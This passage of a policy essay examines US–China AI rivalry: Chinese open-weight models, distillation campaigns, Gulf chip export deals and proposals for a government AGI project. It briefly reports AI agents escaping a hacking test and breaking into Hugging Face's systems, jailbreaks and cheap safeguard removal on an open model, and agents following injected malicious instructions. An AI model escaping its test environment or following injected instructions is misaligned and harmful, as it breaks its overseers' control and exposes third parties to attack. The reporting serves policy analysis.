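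Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, goes further and writes that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI workloads. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve many users directly, and neither downloads nor OpenRouter's traffic would include them. The figures are good evidence that Chinese models lead among open models. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

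### Distillation

Many hawks think Chinese developers gained that position unfairly by training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. This technique, called distillation, is often legitimate, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes how the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and sent requests through resellers, known as "transfer stations", that get around bans on customers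 in China. When an American company blocked one route, the Chinese companies' software switched to another. They also tried to collect the models' chains of reasoning, from which a weaker model can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Fedasiuk, himself a hawk, thinks Washington exaggerates distillation's importance. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change DeepSeek itself made to the model's trial-and-error training, and he expects that a crackdown on distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

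The published numbers do not show how much the distilled answers helped the Chinese developers. The agencies found that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 50 billion distilled tokens would be only about a third of one percent of the total. But a small set of excellent examples late in training can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. Only the Chinese developers could run the experiments needed to measure the effect.

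The chairmen's concern about distillation is in tension with their call for American open models, because China would also get any weights that American companies publish. A Chinese laboratory needs false accounts to distil a closed model in bulk, but it could download an American open model and train it further without deceiving anybody. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the conservative Manhattan Institute, gives fear of distillation as one reason the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed.

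### The safety objection

*Beijing's AI Playbook* also contains evidence for the safety advocates' objection to open weights. About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, could also build working cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

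An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, because they can be removed. The committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $4,400. Doing so cut its refusals from roughly 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with the previous version, GLM-5.2, cost about $46. At that price, someone could remove the safeguards and make 100 attempts on a network for about $9,000.

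Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so its findings need outside support. CAISI gave some by calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The security company Irregular also got its best result yet from an openly available model, though the result was modest. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These findings are compatible, because a model can match what Anthropic had in April and still be well behind the leading models in October.

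Other open models look less alarming. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint US–UK test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved breaking into software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

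But the trend is bad for defenders. In July AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a lag of about four months. AISI regards this lag as time for people with access to closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same tools. Its tests used simulated networks without human defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

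Open-weight models have already been misused in at least one serious case outside the laboratory. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, though the attacker might have been able to break in another way.

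### Whether an American model would be safer

An equally capable American open model would carry the same risk of misuse, because a criminal could retrain it just as easily. It would solve other problems that matter more to hawks. Some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in China. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report on Chinese AI, cites CAISI's September 2025 finding that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Such instructions might reach an agent through a web page or an email. An honest company would be safer using an American model that resisted them, but an attacker could remove that resistance from his own copy.

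Simon Hedlin (2026) defends American open models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He argues that dangerous open models will spread whatever the United States does, so it should at least supply better ones. He thinks American researchers are best placed to find ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models and build safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. Other countries could then copy these methods, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. His hope is reasonable, but AISI warns that no current approach guarantees safety, and a safer American model would not stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3 instead.

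Hugging Face makes a broader case in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter it signed in July with Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 21 other organisations. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are very hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models, and that a model's faults are more likely to be found when more people can study it. They also object to leaving powerful AI with a few closed companies, whose systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

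Hugging Face had experienced the last problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into its systems. The incident is a fair reason to doubt that closed models are safe by default. But the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, since Hugging Face hosts them and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

Defenders can benefit from a strong model before attackers have one, which weakens the argument for releasing open models to help defenders. Those to whom Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But this arrangement leaves out every hospital and small software project that Anthropic did not select, and an open model would reach them.

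The risk depends more on when a model is released than on the developer's nationality. Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and a Chinese open model gains it in June. If an American company releases an equally capable open model in July, attackers gain little they did not already have. If it does so in February, defenders lose four months of preparation. Hedlin's argument justifies only the July release.

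The chairmen's proposal could therefore be fairly safe if American open models only matched Chinese ones. But customers would then have less reason to switch to the American models, unless they were also cheap and reliable. And if each country tried to release a slightly better open model than the other, attackers would have access to increasingly capable models.

### Who wants open models

Hawks have not settled on one policy. Moolenaar and Garbarino want American open models and limits on Chinese ones in sensitive places. Fedasiuk would rather keep distillation legal and sanction companies that use fraud to extract American capabilities, arguing that a ban on distillation would protect two or three leading laboratories and hurt everyone else. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring them. Its paper *Test, Standardize, Restrict*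 (2026) recommends more testing and direct action to weaken China's AI developers.

Other hawks have supported controls that could also apply to American weights. Days after R1 appeared, Josh Hawley introduced his bill to ban exports of AI technology to China. Read broadly, that ban would have included publishing weights that people in China can download. The case for such a limit was stronger when PLA researchers were using Llama. In July 2026 a tender for a PLA cyber training centre required DeepSeek, so the Chinese military now has a domestic supplier. A ban could still matter if an American company planned to publish a model much better than DeepSeek's.

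Safety researchers are also divided. According to Hedlin, some expect governments to ban open-weight models before long. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would make attacks much worse, although OpenAI competes with such models. But AISI, which documented the same danger in July, needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Scientists need to examine a model's internals to learn how it produces an answer, and without open weights most of them would need permission from the company whose model they are studying.

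China hawks and AI safety advocates both want a lot from the release of GLM-5.3. Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Outside researchers can now study why, but neither they nor Zhipu can recall the model if someone discovers a worse problem.

Zhipu delayed the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model. The Manhattan Institute would make such delays routine. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other threats. In exchange, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. Hedlin would also have the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. Small companies can already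 train open models with much less money. OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China* reports that Arcee AI, a Californian start-up, trained one in 33 days.

Evaluating models before release suits both hawks and safety advocates as long as American models pass. If an American model fails while an equally dangerous Chinese model is already available, a hawk can argue that withholding the American one only loses America customers. A safety advocate could answer that the next American model will be stronger than anything China has released, and that evaluators who approve one dangerous release will find it harder to refuse the next.

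## The 2025 Gulf chip deals

Hawks who want more American open-weight models fear that other countries will otherwise build on Chinese ones. Some hawks make the same argument about chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration acted on this argument by agreeing to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of American AI chips. Supporters expected the sales to extend American power by tying two rich states to American technology. Critics thought the United States was giving up some of that power, because the chips would be in countries where China is also active.

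### The fight over G42

The argument started over G42, an AI firm backed by Abu Dhabi's government. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House China committee, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), Gallagher accused G42 of dealing with Huawei and other blacklisted Chinese companies, and linked its chief executive, Peng Xiao, to a network of firms that he said supported China's military. Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI did business with G42, and Gallagher feared that this exposed them to theft directed by Beijing.

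In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. In July John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, and Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the White House for an intelligence briefing before the deal reached its second phase. That phase would involve transferring restricted chips and model weights, The Japan Times (2024) reported.

The two chairmen did not oppose the deal. In their letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), they supported the administration's work with companies like Microsoft to strengthen American dominance in AI. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) acknowledged in an explainer that the partnership could improve relations with the UAE, but warned that it could also open a "backdoor" to China's surveillance state and military research.

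Biden's own officials were also split. Raimondo led a group that wanted to give foreign partners American AI technology so that China could not dominate their markets, while national security officials were quietly reviewing the licences Microsoft needed. An article from the Center for a New American Security, *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), supported Raimondo's group but acknowledged that partnerships like this one meant "rolling the dice". As the title suggests, both groups wanted to weaken China's position in AI, but they disagreed about whether sending chips to Abu Dhabi would do that.

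### The diffusion rule and its repeal

Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 capped chip imports by the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which were not among the 18 close allies it exempted. The rule also limited the share of its computing power that a company could move abroad, as Turkel explains in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*.

Nury Turkel, then at the Hudson Institute, wanted much tougher penalties for smuggling chips to China but thought the rule was a mistake. He argued that a country that could not buy enough Nvidia chips might settle for weaker ones from Huawei and come to depend on China, and that American chipmakers would lose sales that pay for their research. He also objected that the caps punished countries with no record of diverting chips, but he named the UAE, along with Hong Kong and Malaysia, as a known grey-market hub that needed more scrutiny.

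On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. That day, the department warned companies about the consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

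Kessler repealed the rule by telling his staff not to enforce it. In July 2026 the regulations still required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The government was enforcing that requirement only for certain countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in places such as China. A later administration could, in principle, start enforcing it everywhere.

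### What the governments agreed

Two days after the repeal, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, starting with one gigawatt, and American companies would operate the data centres. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power. The two governments would cooperate on checking customers' identities, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees" against diversion. The announcement did not specify the number of chips or mention inspections.

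The Emirati ambassador named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as G42's partners, and said they planned to have 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The UAE also promised to invest matching sums in AI infrastructure in the United States. The preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*.

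The Saudi deals were largely between companies. During Trump's visit to Riyadh that same week, Nvidia said it would supply chips to Humain, a new government-backed AI company, starting with 18,000 GB300s. In November 2025, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, and Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips in all.

### Licences, war and the 2026 rule

At first, the Commerce Department approved far fewer chips than that. On 19 November 2025 it authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to both G42 and Humain (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Officials had argued over licences for companies like G42, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers.

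The politics changed after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. The UAE helped them, and in March Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres there. On 10 July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of close allies with easier access to American technology, citing its help against Iran. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of the group that does not belong to the international export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

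The new rule did not open the UAE to every buyer. It lets three kinds of recipient import advanced AI chips without a licence:

- The Emirati government may do so, including its armed forces but not state-owned companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries may do so: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Musk's xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may do so until 6 April 2027. To keep the privilege they must become American companies by then or apply again.

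Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or the department's approval. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the change would end the debate inside the administration over companies like G42. Once a company no longer has to apply for a licence, officials lose the chance to refuse a sale or attach conditions.

G42 has considered selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the rule and disputed what he called inaccurate commentary about it (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

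Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, objected, citing reported concerns that sensitive technology might be diverted to China. She also said that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment firm MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The July rule promises MGX a favourable review of its licence applications. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The link makes the administration a poor judge of whether G42 is trustworthy, although it does not prove that anyone traded chips for money.

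Construction of the campus has moved more slowly than the diplomacy. After Iran's armed forces named the campus as a target in April, Emirati planners began redrawing it as a network of smaller, fortified sites across the country, some of them underground, according to six unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays their account and notes that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Electricity is another constraint. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. A G42 company has finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, and is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

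### How much computing power is at stake

A Saudi project offers a guide to how many chips a given amount of power can run. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, five gigawatts would run about 1.6 million chips.

For the American total, we can use David Feith's estimate to the Senate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The comparison assumes that the Gulf chips are about as powerful as a B300, that all the promised power goes to AI, and that the power figures for the Emirati and Saudi projects are measured in the same way.

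| Project | Power | Chips | Share of American output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two Emirati buildings | 200 MW | 64,000 | 0.9% |
| First phase of the Emirati campus | 1 GW | 320,000 | 4.7% |
| Full Emirati campus | 5 GW | 1.6 million | 23% |
| Humain's planned purchases | 1.9 GW | 600,000 | 8.7% |

These shares are rough. If a chip needed only two kilowatts, the full Emirati campus would hold 2.5 million chips, or 36% of a year's output. But G42 will need years to fill the campus. If filling it took five years and American output stayed at the 2026 level, the campus would take less than 5% of the chips made in that time. OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease a ten-gigawatt campus, twice the size of the full Emirati one (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

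The Gulf deals would not move most frontier compute abroad. The capacity in place today is under 1% of a year's chip output. The full plans would still give two Gulf monarchies enough chips to train frontier models, if the monarchies controlled those chips.

### The case for selling

Supporters argue that American sales keep Huawei out and, separately, that the sales bind the buyer to the United States.

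The Huawei argument is weak at this scale. Humain alone wants nearly four times as many chips as Feith's highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, so Huawei could not have filled the order even if China had needed none of the chips. Turkel's worry makes more sense for small countries, whose orders Huawei could fill. It would also apply to the Gulf if Huawei's output grew several times larger.

The argument that the deals bind the Gulf to American technology is better. Lutnick wanted American companies to run the data centres and sell cloud services from Abu Dhabi across the region. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, pushed to export the whole American "stack" of chips, models and software. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) is hostile to this policy but helps explain why it might work. It cites the technology policy scholar Marietje Schaake, who argues that AI becomes so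 embedded in infrastructure and defence that customers find it costly to change suppliers. Countries that lease access to American systems also learn less about building their own.

But the United States becomes dependent too. American companies now have expensive equipment on Emirati soil, beside an air base that Iran has threatened, which gives Washington a new reason to defend the UAE. The UAE has already obtained trade privileges that Israel lacks, and with 1.6 million chips on its territory, it would be in a good position to ask for more.

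### Diversion, renting and autocracy

Moolenaar and McCaul mainly feared that technology sold to G42 would end up with the Chinese Communist Party. Someone could ship the chips to China, or a Chinese company could rent them where they are, and these two routes call for different checks.

Smuggling chips out of large data centres is fairly easy to police, because an inspector can count the racks and an operator would notice the loss of thousands of chips. The Commerce Department already keeps an export control officer in the UAE. If Chinese customers rent the chips instead, the chips stay in place, so only customer records would reveal it. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that Beijing could end up renting the Emirati capacity.

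China hawks worry about Chinese companies renting chips on the campus because even a tenth of the full site would give them the use of 160,000 chips, as many as the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. The 2025 agreement is meant to prevent this, since it restricts who may use the campus and calls for identity checks. But a Chinese company could rent through a front company, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend licensing to rented chips, has passed only the House.

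A third objection concerns the Gulf governments themselves, and would hold even if no Chinese company ever gained access. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that Gulf dictatorships could steal the weights of an AGI or seize the data centres. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which Wired reported in July 2025. He said Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He also said in the memo that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, which weakens his position but does not refute his argument.

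### What a safety advocate would ask

Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry about who holds power, and a hawk who also saw the Gulf's rulers as a threat could share that worry. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has other questions, which would remain even if the UAE were a democracy.

One question is who could inspect or stop a training run in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI were training a model there, Washington could order the company to halt, much as it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Washington would have far less power over a model that the Emirati government trained on its own chips, which that government is now allowed to import without a licence. The United States could refuse to sell it more chips, but that would not stop the ones already there from running.

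Making G42 an American company would bring it more firmly under American law. This should reassure hawks, because they care who controls the buyer. It offers safety advocates much less, since no federal law requires companies to report large training runs, even in the United States.

The weights need guarding as well. A company that serves customers from Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of its model there, and stealing that one copy would be enough to obtain the model. Biden's rule would have controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models, as Baker McKenzie noted when the Commerce Department dropped it. The July 2026 rule deals with chips and servers. Splitting the campus into many sites would protect it from missiles, but each site that held a model would be another place to steal it from. Hawks can agree with safety advocates about all of this, though hawks worry mostly about Chinese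 thieves.

They disagree more about whether the deals speed up AI. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American laboratory cannot have, and the total number of chips in the world stays the same. If American developers are short of electricity instead, the Gulf lets chipmakers sell chips that would otherwise have no power supply. Emirati money for data centres in the United States would put still more chips to use. Lutnick counts that investment as a benefit, but someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast to be made safe would see it as a harm that strict customer checks would not reduce.

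### Who moved apart

The sharpest disagreement was among the China hawks themselves. Gallagher, Moolenaar and McCaul pressed the Biden administration over G42. Raimondo favoured such partnerships, but she also wanted to keep China from dominating AI. At the Hudson Institute, Michael Sobolik defended limits on sales to third countries, while Turkel attacked the diffusion rule. After Trump announced the Emirati deal in 2025, Moolenaar's committee called for verifiable safeguards before any further agreements, which put it at odds with Lutnick and Sacks. Sacks belongs to the tech right, but Raimondo and Turkel do not, so the disagreement was not simply between business and security interests.

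Amodei reached a position close to Moolenaar's, for overlapping reasons. Neither position determines what a safety advocate should think of a well-guarded campus under American control. A hawk who trusted its security could approve of it, while someone worried about the pace of AI could still object.

In November 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the three chip bills that hawks want in the defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require monitoring that could help officials notice if chips left Abu Dhabi, but would not help them find out who was renting the chips or what the renters were training.

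## A government project to build AGI

Companies would run the data centres on the Emirati campus, and companies also build America's frontier models. Some hawks and some safety advocates think the US government should take charge before anyone reaches AGI. They often call this a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The name covers at least four different arrangements:

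- The government could pay for computers, data and research, and let scientists and companies decide what to build.
- It could form a partnership with the leading laboratories, which would stay private but work under government contracts and security rules.
- It could nationalise the laboratories, so that it owned the models and employed the people who train them.
- The military could run a secret programme, as it did in the 1940s, and hide it from the public and most of Congress.

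The argument is about arrangements that would let the government decide which models to train and who may use them. Grants for science are fairly uncontroversial.

### The first proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the first prominent case for a government AGI project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and presented it mainly as a forecast. He expected Washington to neglect AGI until a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, and then to move as abruptly as it had over Covid in March 2020. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would have merged more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers would have moved to a secure site. He also expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

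Aschenbrenner thought the government might nationalise the laboratories, but he expected a partnership closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, which builds military aircraft under contract and also sells commercial airliners. The partnership would operate with wartime secrecy, but he wanted more oversight than there was of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice-president did not know about. He suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

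*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, found that by May 2026 most of his forecasts about technology were holding up, but most of his political proposals had not been carried out. The AI laboratories had not merged, and Congress had not spent the trillions of dollars he called for. Some of his deadlines are still a year or two away.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, formally recommended such a project. Its *2024 Report to Congress* calls for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which lists this first among its ten key recommendations. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

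The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and authority for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before others. Both tools suit a partnership better than nationalisation. The commission did not include a safety test or explain who would control the finished system. It defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most writers call superintelligence, so it was asking Congress to race towards the technology that safety advocates fear most.

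The commission seems to have lost interest since then. None of the public recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls for an AGI project, although one recommendation on advanced technology is classified. The commission instead proposed a national race in quantum computing, with a goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. It also proposed letting Chinese customers rent the most powerful AI chips through the cloud, under licence, but not buy them.

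USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to model weights. The AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), are defensive. They include security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and a requirement that companies selling advanced chips to China certify that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI project. On 3 December, according to USCC, two commissioners who had approved the 2024 recommendation, Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller, were calling for tighter chip controls.

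### The case for government control

Anyone who wants the government to direct the work, and not just help pay for it, has to defend four claims:

1. Companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies.
2. Only a government can gather enough chips, power and talent.
3. Elected officials should control superintelligence, not company executives.
4. A national project would get there before China.

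Aschenbrenner thought the danger of theft was almost enough to justify a project by itself. If stealing model weights became Chinese intelligence's top priority, a laboratory would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring of its staff and physical protection for its data centres, and only a government can provide some of that. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the CCP has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory already. But it also warns that espionage and the supply chain, among other obstacles, would make a national project hard to secure.

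The government could provide much of this protection without directing the research. Strict vetting would also keep some of the best people out of a project, because a security clearance normally requires American citizenship and the leading AI firms rely heavily on technical staff born abroad. Many of these staff are now citizens, but the project would have to turn away the rest, some of whom might take what they know to a competitor.

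The claim about scale has weakened since 2024, because companies have raised enormous sums by themselves, and OpenAI's ten-gigawatt campus needed no national project. A merger would still give the combined laboratory a jump in computing power. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year and that three equal laboratories pool their chips. The merged project could immediately attempt a run three times larger than any of them could manage alone. Each would otherwise have reached that size in

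log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months.

That is slightly longer than the highest recent estimate of America's lead over China, so pooling could matter a good deal. But the gain comes only once, and moving the researchers, choosing between rival methods and renegotiating contracts could use up most of it. The laboratories would also no longer push one another to improve.

The government would also struggle to hire. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) blames pay caps, slow recruitment and rules that make officials sell their investments. The brief, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommends that Congress create a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. A partnership would partly avoid the problem because companies would keep paying the researchers, but nationalised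 laboratories would face all of it. Aschenbrenner himself was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thought leaving superintelligence to start-ups was worse.

Aschenbrenner was more persuasive about control. If superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon, a chief executive who commands it could overthrow the government, and no law of corporate governance was written with that in mind. The US military could already seize power by force, but courts, laws and habits that have lasted for centuries stop it, including officers' willingness to refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner trusted these more than the special boards that AI companies had set up to restrain themselves.

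But superintelligence could weaken the same checks. An army of AI systems might have no officers who would refuse orders. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that AI-driven surveillance could support "an unshakable totalitarian regime", in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. A president who wants to misuse AI today needs help from a company, which can refuse. Under a single national project, he would need help only from the people he had appointed to run it.

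A government AGI project makes most sense as a way to beat China if Beijing has one too. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House China committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). The White House has also had doubts about AGI as a goal. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Officials who agree with him have little reason to spend trillions of dollars on a project to build it.

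### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took AGI far more seriously than Krishnan did and still opposed a Manhattan Project. Two months after Wang paid for the newspaper page about winning the AI war, he and his co-authors argued that trying to win by building a superintelligence first would provoke an attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China has reason to stop an American project to build superintelligence, whether or not the United States could control the result. If the United States kept control, it could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". If it lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

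A government that felt threatened could begin by spying on the project, then degrade training runs through covert cyberattacks, attack power supplies more openly, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that such attacks would be easy enough, and AI projects visible enough, to discourage either country from rushing to build superintelligence. A Manhattan Project would be a better target and would alarm rivals more, because it would put the most valuable chips and researchers in a few places and announce their purpose.

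Data centres are vulnerable, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's in the UAE showed, though Iran was fighting a war, not trying to prevent AGI. It is less clear that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. To prevent a superintelligence, it would have to act before the danger was clear, based on its own guess about when a training run had gone too far.

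Rendall and colleagues explain that this guess would be poor because nobody can count AI the way satellites count planes and missiles, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about who was ahead. One of them might also fear that AI would soon locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to answer a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from locating them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

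If an American project shut out Chinese hackers completely, Beijing would lose its least violent ways of slowing the project and tracking its progress. A project that China could not hack but could easily bomb might therefore be more dangerous than one with a few leaks. Hawks would still want the security, because without it China could steal the model.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They accept the hawks' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. The greater the advantage, the more reason a rival has to go to war over it. A system powerful enough to defeat every other country would also be very hard to control, and a government that did control it could escape the limits of liberal democracy.

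They conclude that the two governments are in what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will hold back too. The governments would then race out of suspicion, not because their interests really conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a race is inevitable, but it will not persuade a hawk who believes that the CCP would risk losing control for a chance at dominance, and who therefore still sees a prisoner's dilemma.

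### Safety advocates who want a project

Aschenbrenner's essay appealed to some safety advocates because he had worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI and gave safety as one of his reasons for a government project. He argued that competing laboratories are afraid to slow down, whereas a single project could use part of its lead for safety work. He doubted that ordinary regulation could achieve this, because in a rapid takeoff officials would have to make such decisions within days and with ambiguous evidence.

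A simple calculation shows when one project would be safer. Imagine four laboratories, each with an independent 3% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The chance that at least one of them does so is

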